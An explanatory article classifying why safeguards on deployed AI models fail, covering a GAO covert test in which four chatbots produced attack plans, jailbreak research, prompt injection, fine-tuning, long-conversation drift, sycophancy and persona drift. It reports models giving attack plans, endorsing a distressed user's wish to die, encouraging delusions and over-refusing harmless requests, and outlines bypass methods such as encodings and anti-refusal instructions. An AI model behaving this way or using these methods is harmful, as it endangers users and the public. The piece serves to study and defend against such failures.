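# How safeguards on deployed AI models have failed: a classification by cause

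## What safeguards does a deployed model have, and what counts as a failure?

A safeguard, which developers also call a "mitigation", is any measure meant to stop an AI model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Most of the models discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. These models learn from enormous collections of text, and they learn a good deal about explosives and poisons in the process. Companies that release them therefore train them to decline some requests, run separate filters around them and give them written instructions.

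The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, concludes in its briefing *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no generative AI system now in use is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. According to GAO, the basic difficulty is that these systems cannot easily tell a harmless request from a malicious one. Some failures involve no attacker, such as when a developer edits an instruction badly or a situation arises that the model's training never covered.

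### The path of one request

Suppose that a bank runs a customer-service assistant on a model that it rents from a developer, and a visitor asks the assistant how to build a bomb. In a fully equipped system, the request goes through these steps:

1. The bank's software puts a system prompt in front of the visitor's message. This is text that the bank or the developer wrote in advance, for instance an instruction to discuss only accounts and payments. The model receives the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the new message as one continuous text.
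2. An input classifier scores the request. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold that the developer has chosen, the request stops here and the visitor sees a standard notice.
3. Otherwise the model writes an answer. Its safety training, which follows the main training run, makes a refusal the likely result.
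4. An output classifier scores the answer. In some systems it does so while the model is still writing, and can cut the answer off midway.
5. The company keeps a log. Automated searches and human reviewers later go through suspicious conversations, and the company can suspend the account or, in severe cases, call the police.

Many products lack one or more of these layers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the same layers in its report on mitigations and notes that its members typically combine several.

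The simplest classifier is a second language model instructed to say whether a text is harmful. It is easy to set up, but running it on every message is slow and takes a lot of computation. Developers can instead train a model for the job, as Meta did with Llama Guard, but this takes more work beforehand. A linear probe takes the least computation to run. It is a small formula that detects a pattern associated with harmful content in the numbers the main model computes while answering, and engineers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than any of these, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

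Developers also use safeguards that are separate from the handling of each request. They filter dangerous material out of the training text, check the identity of users who want fewer restrictions, and limit which files and tools a model can use. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set by training) and run a copy without the developer's system prompt, classifiers or logs. That copy keeps only the safeguards that training put into the parameters.

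After its main training run, a model continues whatever text it is given, harmful or not. Safety training usually has two stages. In the first, the developer collects example conversations, some pairing a harmful request with a polite refusal and others pairing an ordinary request with a helpful answer, and trains the model to imitate them. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same request, and human raters choose the ones they prefer, or another AI system rates the answers against a written set of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Training then gradually adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

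The result is a change in how the model tends to respond. According to the Frontier Model Forum, current methods modify surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities, including the model's knowledge, in place. The tendency is also probabilistic, because a model normally picks each word by a weighted random draw. It can therefore refuse a request once and answer the same request another time.

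This is one reason for stacking layers. Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail, as FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports. How much stacking helps depends on whether the layers make the same mistakes. Suppose three layers each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are independent, one harmful request in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same requests, because the same innocent wording misleads each of them, one in ten gets past, and the second and third layers add nothing. Real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, so the number of layers is not enough to work out how much protection they give.

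### What counts as a failure

A safeguard has failed when it was active on a deployed system, someone had stated what it should do, and the system did otherwise. The statement can be a published usage policy, a system prompt, or a developer's description of its own filter.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a covert test in which safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a bomb meant to kill many people or an attack on the electrical grid. According to Brinsa's *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), a consultant's commentary on the report, the investigators posed as ordinary subscribers with limited knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from research organisations and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised follow-ups to each system's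 answers. Every platform's safeguards intervened at some point by refusing a request, removing text or suspending an account. Yet every platform also produced, in under 12 hours, information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Experts, including a bomb squad commander, checked the results, but GAO did not build anything. According to the report's summary page, the information was not new, but the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

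This case meets all the conditions. The refusals show that safeguards were in force, and the companies pointed GAO to their existing policies, but the models still produced the plans.

The failure rate depends on whether one counts single responses or whole conversations. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three, or about 0.9%, that fell short of its current policy. Yet the conversations as a whole gave the investigators what they wanted. Where the rule forbids helping with an attack, the whole conversation is the better unit, because someone can piece together a plan from several answers.

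The absence of a safeguard does not count as a safeguard failure. If a developer publishes a model's parameters without a classifier and someone extracts a dangerous answer, the release may have been a bad decision, but no classifier failed. Harm that the developer's rules allow does not count either. For example, GAO's 2025 briefing classifies content as inadvertently harmful when a system fails to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. This is a safeguard failure if the developer had trained or instructed the model to discourage that interest. If the developer had never addressed the matter, the fault lies in the rules.

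Under this definition, a company that promises little has fewer ways to fail than one with long, specific rules, so counts of failures are a poor way to rank developers. They are more useful for finding causes, because investigators can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's stated intention.

A safeguard also fails when it blocks a harmless request. If a nurse asks which dose of a common painkiller is dangerous and the model refuses, the system has not done what its developers intended. Engineers call this a false positive. If false positives did not count as failures, a system that refused everything would have a perfect record. The Frontier Model Forum describes an inherent trade-off in which a detector that catches more harmful requests tends to block more harmless ones too. False positives therefore limit how strict a developer can make its safeguards.

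### What different kinds of evidence can show

Evidence of failures comes from harm in real use, developers' own admissions, covert tests of live products, and laboratory tests of released models. These are listed roughly from strongest to weakest as proof that a safeguard failed in deployment. The order is nearly reversed for showing why it failed, because laboratory researchers can change one thing at a time, while investigators of a crime usually have a single case and nothing to compare it with.

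Gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that one shooting the press has linked to a chatbot, at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia in February 2026, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Such harm can't be dismissed as artificial, but brief reports of it seldom show what the user typed or which safeguards were running. They can leave open whether any safeguard failed and whether the attacker would have managed without the model. They also don't show how often such attempts succeed, since nobody knows how many people tried and failed. ABC News mentions one failed attempt, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, by users in Yemen who tried to build missiles with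 its model.

In some cases from real use, a model gave dangerous answers but no injury is known. The Next Web reports that hundreds of ChatGPT users asked about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded the model. Specialists in biology and terrorism examined some of the conversations and judged the information dangerously accurate, and OpenAI banned the accounts. The later layers of safeguards worked, but only after users had received the answers.

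A developer has logs, settings and a history of changes that outsiders lack, so it can often name the cause when its safeguard fails. Admitting the failure also goes against its own interest. However, the company chooses which incidents to publish and judges its own safeguards. Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, described a discussion with one of the tested companies about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company's representatives counted a third of the results as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections towards something less harmful. FedScoop reports that Walsh was unimpressed because the investigators had got the information they were after.

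In a covert test, the developer cannot prepare, and investigators use the same product as customers, with its safeguard layers switched on. A single success by the investigators proves that a failure is possible but gives much less information about how likely one is, and GAO ran its experiment only once with each platform, according to ABC News. The results also can't be used to rank the four products, because each faced only one scenario and GAO withheld which result belongs to which company. Anthropic disputed the comparison between models in its response. Outsiders also have trouble seeing which layer acted. Brinsa writes that two companies deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and that GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

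The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to Mascaro (2026) in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. The public did not see the results of the spring tests until November. By then all four companies were saying their products had improved, which only a second test could check.

Covert testers may also apply their own standard. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and found that eight of ten chatbots assisted in planning attacks. Its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said the requests should have prompted an immediate and total refusal, IBTimes UK reports. That standard seems reasonable, but establishing a safeguard failure still requires comparing each answer with the rules of the company that runs the chatbot.

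Laboratory researchers can send thousands of prompts to a released model, repeat them, and vary the wording or the training while holding everything else fixed. This lets them measure how often attacks succeed and, if the experiment is well designed, identify why. They often test the bare model, without the classifiers and account bans that protect it in deployment, so a high success rate in the laboratory may overstate the danger of the product. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that many developers err on the side of caution in their own tests by giving testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have.

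### Attack success rate and repeated tries

Laboratory tests usually measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the prohibited output. If 12 attempts in 400 succeed, the rate is 3%. The rate depends on which requests the researchers chose, how they scored the answers and how many tries they allowed.

A model that answers a harmless question has not failed, so poorly chosen test requests can make an evaluation's results misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines an earlier evaluation of jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards. That evaluation reported its highest success rate, over 80% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy prohibited. The paper calls this conclusion misleading because the test requests did not properly represent conduct that the policy forbids.

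Researchers often use another AI model to score answers, and its mistakes can distort the measured compliance rate. Suppose a model complies with 1% of harmful requests, and the automated judge recognises all of those but also mistakes 2% of refusals for compliance. The measured rate will be about 3%, and about two thirds of the recorded "successes" will be errors. An answer can also sound compliant but be useless. GAO's experts applied a far stricter test when they asked whether the plans would work.

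*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the accuracy of the judge from decisions about how many attempts to make and how to combine them, and examines how such decisions change a study's conclusions. The arithmetic shows why they can. Let *p* be the chance that one try succeeds. The chance that *n* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

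1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and *n* = 200, this gives 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. An attacker has an even chance of success after 69 tries. If the developer cuts *p* tenfold, to 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 200 tries succeeds is still about 18%. The same safeguard can therefore have a reported failure rate of 1% or 87%, depending on the number of tries, so comparing one study's single-try rate with another's best-of-200 rate doesn't show which model is safer.

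The formula holds only if every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and this is often false. The 1% may be an average over very different requests. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 200 times then has a 1% chance of success, not the 87% the formula gives. Real requests differ less, but the formula still overestimates the chance of success whenever some requests are easier than others and an attacker keeps repeating one request.

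Learning from earlier attempts has the opposite effect. GAO's prewritten prompts failed to get past the safeguards on all four platforms, but its improvised follow-ups succeeded on all four. An estimate of *p* based only on the prewritten prompts would have been near zero and led to a wrong forecast that the product was safe.

A more general formula allows for both effects: 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the chance that a try succeeds after all earlier ones have failed. An attacker who learns raises the later values of *p*, but a developer can reduce them to zero for that account by suspending it in time. According to Brinsa, one company suspended GAO's covert account, but only after the testing had ended.

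## How can the failures be sorted by cause?

An attack success rate measures how often a safeguard fails, but not why. Two products might both fail on 3% of attempts, one because a customer retrained the model and the other because someone deleted a line from the system prompt. The first needs more safety training, while the second only needs the deleted line restored.

Much of the work on causes starts from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which traced successful jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training that it named competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Researchers still use the pair to sort attacks, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

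### Two weaknesses of safety training

A chat model's training has several aims: to predict ordinary text, to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. These aims compete when a user asks for something harmful in a way that makes a refusal look like disobedience, or like a very improbable piece of text. Wei and colleagues point to the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 inherited. In simplified form, that training maximised

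(rating of the answer) − *β* × (distance from the original model) + *γ* × (skill at predicting ordinary text),

where *β* and *γ* are weights that the developer chooses. Safety enters only through the rating, which also rewards helpfulness. The other terms pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Training settles on a compromise, and a prompt that makes refusing costly enough in other respects can tip the model into answering.

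Mismatched generalization happens because safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the main training run. The main run includes rare languages, codes and odd formats, while safety training uses far fewer examples, most of them in ordinary language. A model may therefore understand an unusual input well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

To test both ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety tests, so the developers had already trained against such requests. They then ran the three best methods on 317 further requests, all of which GPT-4 and Claude refused without a jailbreak. The researchers labelled each output by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear, but did not check whether the answers would have worked.

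GPT-4 answered 3% of the 32 requests when asked plainly, and Claude answered none. The best single method raised this to 94% for GPT-4 and 84% for Claude. Each model answered every request under at least one of 28 methods.

The comparisons in which the researchers changed only one element give better evidence about cause. GPT-4 answered 25% of requests when added instructions discouraged refusing and none when those instructions were reversed, so the conflict with refusal mattered, not just the presence of extra rules. To test mismatched generalization, the researchers encoded the requests. GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo, answering 34% of the encoded requests compared with 3%. Of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs, 91% were unclear, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

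This evidence is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data or the models' internal workings. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured two signals inside open-weight models, one that marks a request as harmful and another that marks a commitment to refuse. Attacks that gave the model a persona suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, as competing objectives would predict. Attacks that disguised requests as computer code suppressed both signals, which fits mismatched generalization. Rewording attacks suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active, a pattern that neither competing objectives nor mismatched generalization obviously explains.

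### Does a larger model cure them?

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data would not by themselves fix either weakness. The conflict between aims comes from what training rewards, so a larger model would still have it. Mismatched generalization might get worse, because a larger model learns more skills that safety training would have to cover. They therefore argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

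Later tests mostly support this. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models ranging from under 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Without safety training, size helped on some tasks and not on others. In judging film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest in its family. In spam detection, one model did worse than another a fiftieth of its size. However, when the researchers trained models against attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples to become robust, and the attacker's advantage, measured in computing power needed, shrank as models grew. Size seems to help a developer who also does safety training, though most of these tasks were much simpler than a chat assistant's work.

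Commercial models show a similar pattern. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, scores on a science test explain only about a tenth of the variation in models' robustness to attack (*R*² = 0.097). Yet the institute's testers needed ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by the companies, for instance in separate classifiers.

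The same goes for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them as if its user had given them. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that such attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest with 13 models, in which robustness depended more on a model's family and training method than on its capability. Size also doesn't reliably protect models that score text, which work much like classifiers. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes and found that the middle one was generally the most robust.

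### A revision based on training data

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) redefines the two weaknesses as regions of the training data. One region, or domain, contains all the text from the main training run. The safety training examples form two overlapping domains, one helpful and one harmful. Competing objectives correspond to the overlap, where an answer is both helpful and harmful. Mismatched generalization corresponds to the part of the main training data that the safety examples don't cover.

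The taxonomy adds a third weakness, lack of robustness. Here safety training did cover the subject, but with so few examples that a small change in wording can stop the model from refusing. The taxonomy also has a category for mixed attacks, which exploit more than one weakness. Peláez-González and colleagues list ten such methods for text, two of which exploit all three weaknesses. They conclude that mixed attacks are the most persistent threat, because a defence against one weakness leaves the others open.

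The revision defines a gap in coverage more precisely, but outsiders would find it hard to apply. Lack of robustness differs from mismatched generalization only in degree, because it means there were too few examples rather than none, and developers rarely publish the data that would show which occurred. A model that has begun to comply also tends to continue, and the two papers classify attacks that use this tendency differently. Wei and colleagues exploit it through the user's instructions and attribute the failure to competing objectives, whereas Peláez-González and colleagues classify an attacker's tampering with the answer itself as mismatched generalization.

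Both accounts explain why a trained model is open to attack, but neither covers failures caused by a badly edited system prompt or by a customer who accidentally weakens a model's refusals by retraining it on harmless data.

### Five kinds of change

A broader classification can instead group failures by what changed after the developer built and tested the safeguard. Each of the five main possibilities defines a failure class.

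- Distribution shift is a change in the situation. The model meets circumstances unlike those in its safety training, such as a very long conversation, and nobody is trying to defeat the safeguard.
- Fine-tuning changes the weights, another name for the model's parameters. Someone trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples.
- A disguised request changes the form of what the user asks. Its wording, stated purpose or division into parts hides the harm.
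- A capability gain is a change in what the model can do. The safeguard stays as it was and is no longer adequate.
- A developer change is a mistaken edit to a system prompt, or a model or product update, that weakens a safeguard. It includes mistakes by a business that runs its own product on the model.

The table shows how well each of these classes is documented at each layer of safeguards. "Well documented" means that several groups have demonstrated the failure or that a developer has explained it in detail. "Thinly documented" means that there are only a few tests or incidents, or that the cause is still in doubt. "Empty" means that there was no clear public case by late 2026. These grades are judgements, and some could be one level higher or lower.

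| What changed | Safety training | Classifiers | System prompt | Logs and account bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation (distribution shift) | Well documented | Thinly documented | Thinly documented | Empty |
| Weights (fine-tuning) | Well documented | Thinly documented | Thinly documented | Empty |
| Form of request (disguised request) | Well documented | Well documented | Well documented | Thinly documented |
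| Model's abilities (capability gain) | Well documented | Thinly documented | Empty | Thinly documented |
| Developer's settings (developer change) | Well documented | Thinly documented | Well documented | Empty |

The table partly reflects what outsiders can see. Anyone with access to a model can test its refusals, but only the company knows what its reviewers missed in the logs, so an empty cell is weak evidence that a layer is sound.

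There are few recorded cases of fine-tuning defeating a classifier, for a different reason. A separate classifier keeps working when someone retrains the main model, unless it is a linear probe. As the UK AI Security Institute points out, users of an open-weight model can disable the classifier, but that counts as an absent safeguard rather than a failed one.

### Finding the cause of a case

An investigator can look for the cause by reversing one change at a time and checking whether the safeguard works again. Because a model's answers vary by chance, each check needs many repetitions.

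1. Restore the previous system prompt, settings or product version. If the failure stops, a developer change contributed.
2. Send the same request to the model as it was before any further training. If that version refuses, fine-tuning contributed.
3. Ask for the same thing in plain words, with nothing added. If the model refuses, the request's form contributed.
4. Put the same safeguard around an older, less able model. If the failure disappears because that model cannot understand the request or do the task, a capability gain contributed.
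5. Repeat the request in a setting typical of safety training, such as a short conversation. If the model refuses, and nobody had been trying to defeat the safeguard, distribution shift contributed.

The investigator should run all five checks even if the first one finds a cause, since a failure can have several. If the failure persists through every check, probably nothing relevant changed and the safeguard never covered the request. Such gaps fall outside the five classes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute has seen models answer some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

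Suppose a bank's system prompt forbids its assistant to give tax advice. An employee shortens the prompt and accidentally deletes that rule, and the next day the assistant explains tax shelters to customers. Restoring the old prompt stops it. The only cause is a developer change, because the model is the same as before and the customers asked plainly in short, ordinary chats.

Now suppose that a travel agency has a rule against sending passport details outside the company. It fine-tunes a model on harmless booking records, then turns it from a chat assistant into an agent that reads and sends email on its own. The agent starts to leak passport numbers. Engineers test all four combinations and find these failure rates:

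| | Chat assistant | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 5% | 40% |

Fine-tuning alone adds 4 percentage points to the failure rate, and the new setting alone adds 5. If the effects added up, the fine-tuned agent would fail 10% of the time. The other 30 points come from the combination, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two causes. Reversing either change lowers the rate to 5% or 6%, so the case belongs under both fine-tuning and distribution shift.

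Outsiders can rarely run such checks. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) faced this problem in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, which classifies public reports of AI failures. They marked each classification as "known" or "potential", and slightly more than half of those for their first 41 incidents were "potential". They also found an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident, so the travel agency's two causes would not be unusual.

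By the same labels, the cause of the failures in the GAO test of four chatbots is only "potential". The improvised follow-ups succeeded, which suggests that disguised requests were the cause, but GAO could not inspect the companies' settings or repeat the test on older versions.

### Where the classes overlap

Whether a failure counts as distribution shift or a disguised request depends on the user's intention, which the model cannot observe. Suppose a model answers a harmful question in a language that its safety training hardly covered. The failure is distribution shift if the user simply speaks that language, but a disguised request if the user chose it to avoid a refusal. Mismatched generalization explains both cases equally well, but the distinction matters for forecasting because an attacker who meets a refusal will try another disguise, while ordinary speakers will keep writing as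 before.

A failure that appears with a new model version counts as a developer change if the update damaged the safeguard, for example through a badly designed round of training. It counts as a capability gain if the safeguard stayed the same but was no longer adequate for a more capable model. Further training by a customer, or by someone who has downloaded the weights, counts as fine-tuning.

Some experiments involve several causes at once. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on mostly harmless text in an artificial code that the original model could not use. The retrained model gave harmful answers to 13.3% of test requests in ordinary text and 74.3% in the code. They describe the change from ordinary text to the code as a distribution shift. By the definitions above, the result combines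 fine-tuning, a disguised request and a capability gain.

Competing objectives are always present in the model and can contribute to a failure in any row of the table, so they have no row of their own. A disguised request may give the model a legitimate-sounding reason to help. Fine-tuning on obedient answers can shift the model towards helpfulness, as can a system-prompt edit asking for a more agreeable tone. A more capable model is also better at following elaborate instructions that conflict with refusing. In Wei and colleagues' test, the most complex attacks worked on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

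The name "disguised request" is a poor fit for attacks in which the attacker leaves the harmful request in full view and surrounds it with instructions that discourage refusal. The third check still identifies these cases, because the model refuses the request once the extra instructions are removed.

Classifications with other purposes group the same failures differently. A severity scale, such as the one Anthropic has drafted for jailbreaks, helps a company decide what to fix first. But it can separate failures that need the same repair, because a deleted line in a system prompt can be trivial in one product and dangerous in another.

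*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2026) sorts attacks by technique and examines whether the categories help GPT-5 detect jailbreaks. Such categories are useful for detection, but they leave out every failure that involves no attacker. A technique can also stop working while the weakness behind it remains. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. When Wei and colleagues tested the model, it refused every role-play attack and even a harmless request presented in the same way, but some other method still worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

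## Why do safeguards weaken in situations they were not trained for?

Distribution shift occurs when a safeguard faces conditions it was not trained for, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a user may talk to a chatbot for hours or reveal a dangerous plan a little at a time, or the developer may replace the model whose internal numbers a classifier uses. More testing helps but can't rule out such failures, because test conditions never perfectly match actual use. OpenAI acknowledged this after a long-running agent misbehaved in ways its evaluations had missed.

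### Bing's long chats in 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, to a wider audience on 7 February 2023. It soon began "behaving extremely strangely", wrote Willison (2023), a programmer. Kevin Roose of the New York Times published disturbing passages from a two-hour chat. According to TweakTown's *Microsoft tells us why its Bing chatbot went off the rails*, Microsoft had not expected such long sessions.

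A little over a week after the release, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its "designed tone". Microsoft believed that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the tone of the messages it received, but it reported no test of either explanation.

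Microsoft then limited each conversation to six turns. It later raised the limit to 30, which almost nobody reached, according to a Microsoft executive quoted by Search Engine Roundtable in September 2023. The limit prevented long conversations but did not improve the model's behaviour in them, so it is a dependable remedy as long as few people want long conversations.

Some users were deliberately provoking Bing, so distribution shift only partly explains its behavior. Microsoft said that the change of tone took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

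### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

By 2025 many people wanted long conversations with AI models, often about personal troubles. On 26 August 2025, as Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's suicide, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about users in acute distress. It says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short, common exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

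OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the failure occurs, but the company did not give a failure rate, a cause, or the conversation length at which the failure starts. OpenAI also said that a separate safeguard, the classifiers that block harmful answers, sometimes missed such answers because it rated the content as less severe than it was. The company did not connect those misses to conversation length.

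The lawsuit's claims about Adam Raine are allegations. One is that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did, according to the article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. Even if the count is right, it doesn't establish how a safeguard failed, since a message recommending a crisis line also mentions suicide. OpenAI made its admission in general terms, without naming a user or describing what happened in any one conversation. It later reported that a court had coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

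### Why length might matter

One explanation is that safety training consists mostly of short exchanges. If nearly all the examples pair one request with one answer, training has hardly ever rewarded a refusal that comes after 200 messages. This would be a case of mismatched generalization in which the conversation's length is unfamiliar, rather than its format. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), which tests models in mental-health dialogues, notes that most safety evaluations and datasets focus on single messages or short conversations. Good results on such tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave later in a conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models which were safe at the first turn became less so when a user kept pressing.

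None of this shows that short training examples are the cause. To show that, someone would have to train two copies of a model identically except for the length of their safety examples, then compare them in long chats. Outsiders cannot do this with commercial models because they lack the original training data. The explanation is plausible, but it has been directly tested less than the other explanations.

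#### Dilution

A second explanation is that a growing conversation dilutes the instructions and warning signs in it. As a language model writes, a mechanism called attention gives a weight to every earlier token (a word or piece of a word), and the weights add up to 1. A system prompt of 200 tokens makes up a fifth of a conversation of 1,000 tokens, but only a hundredth of one of 20,000. If the model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's weight would fall in the same proportion.

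In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompts as a conversation goes on. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own instruction, such as to always reply in French. In every round, they asked one copy a test question and used a program to score how well it followed its instruction. Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own instruction as the rounds went on and even began to follow its partner's.

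Li and colleagues then measured how much attention a smaller model of the same family gave to the system prompt. Attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote an answer but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Length alone would produce a smooth decline, so it does not fully explain the drop. The researchers say this shows only that attention and obedience fall together. But they also found that boosting attention to the system prompt kept the model more obedient, and reduced its other performance less than two alternative remedies did. This is some evidence that lower attention causes the loss of obedience, though the instructions concerned things like language and format rather than safety, and the models are now old.

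The evidence is stronger for classifiers. *LongGuard* (2026) placed unsafe text among growing amounts of harmless text. The classifiers caught 76% of the unsafe samples at about 250 tokens and 25% at 32,000. A second version of the test repeated the unsafe passage as the text grew, so that harmless material did not dilute it. Detection then fell less, from about 85% to 68%. This comparison suggests that dilution accounts for roughly two thirds of the loss and length for the rest. The classifiers' ability to recognise safe text hardly changed, so a developer who watched only for false positives would not notice the problem.

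Lengthening a model's context with padding does not always reduce refusals. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) gave AI agents harmful and harmless tasks surrounded by irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-nano rarely refused without padding, but its refusal rate rose to nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of padding, while its performance on both kinds of task declined. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. GPT-4.1-nano's added refusals are not much of a safeguard if the model refused because it had lost track of its task.

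#### Agreement

A third explanation is that models become more agreeable as they learn about a user. A chatbot that has supported someone for weeks may go on supporting a plan it should question. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each, and then gave those histories to five models along with ten requests for personal advice. They adapted the requests from Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, if it did not even hint that the user had done anything wrong.

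Without any history, the models gave such answers between 30% and 73% of the time. Adding a short profile of the user, distilled from the full history, raised the rate by 33 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, by 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini and by 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The full history raised it by only 2, 4 and 12 points for the same three models, though by 25 for Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either.

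Some models agree with users more as context grows, but the number of messages is often not the main reason. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the history. Memory features in commercial chatbots work in a similar way, so a user could encounter the effect from the first message of a new chat. However, the experiment concerned everyday quarrels, and an overly kind answer about a quarrel does not necessarily break any safety rule.

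#### Departing from the trained character

Safety training also teaches a model to play a particular character, a helpful and harmless assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compares the average internal activations of three open-weight models when each answers as itself and when it plays about 275 other roles, such as consultant or ghost. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and a model's position along it indicates how close the model is to its trained character.

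The researchers then had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the conversation was about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, although nobody was attempting a jailbreak. At the end of one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. In another, Qwen 3 32B encouraged a user's delusions about having awakened it.

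The cause seems to be what the user says more than how long the conversation has lasted. The content of the latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Long emotional conversations may therefore go wrong because the user's messages become more intimate and each one moves the model away again, not because length itself weakens the safeguards. If so, a cap on conversation length like Bing's would help only indirectly, and safeguards could also fail in a short, intense conversation.

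Lu and colleagues also intervened on the supposed cause. If *h* is the model's internal state at some layer, *v* the assistant direction (of length 1) and *τ* a minimum position, their method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position. If the position is above *τ*, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it up to *τ* and leaves everything else alone. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with this floor in place, the models pointed users towards other people and stopped endorsing their delusions. Across a larger set of prompts, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

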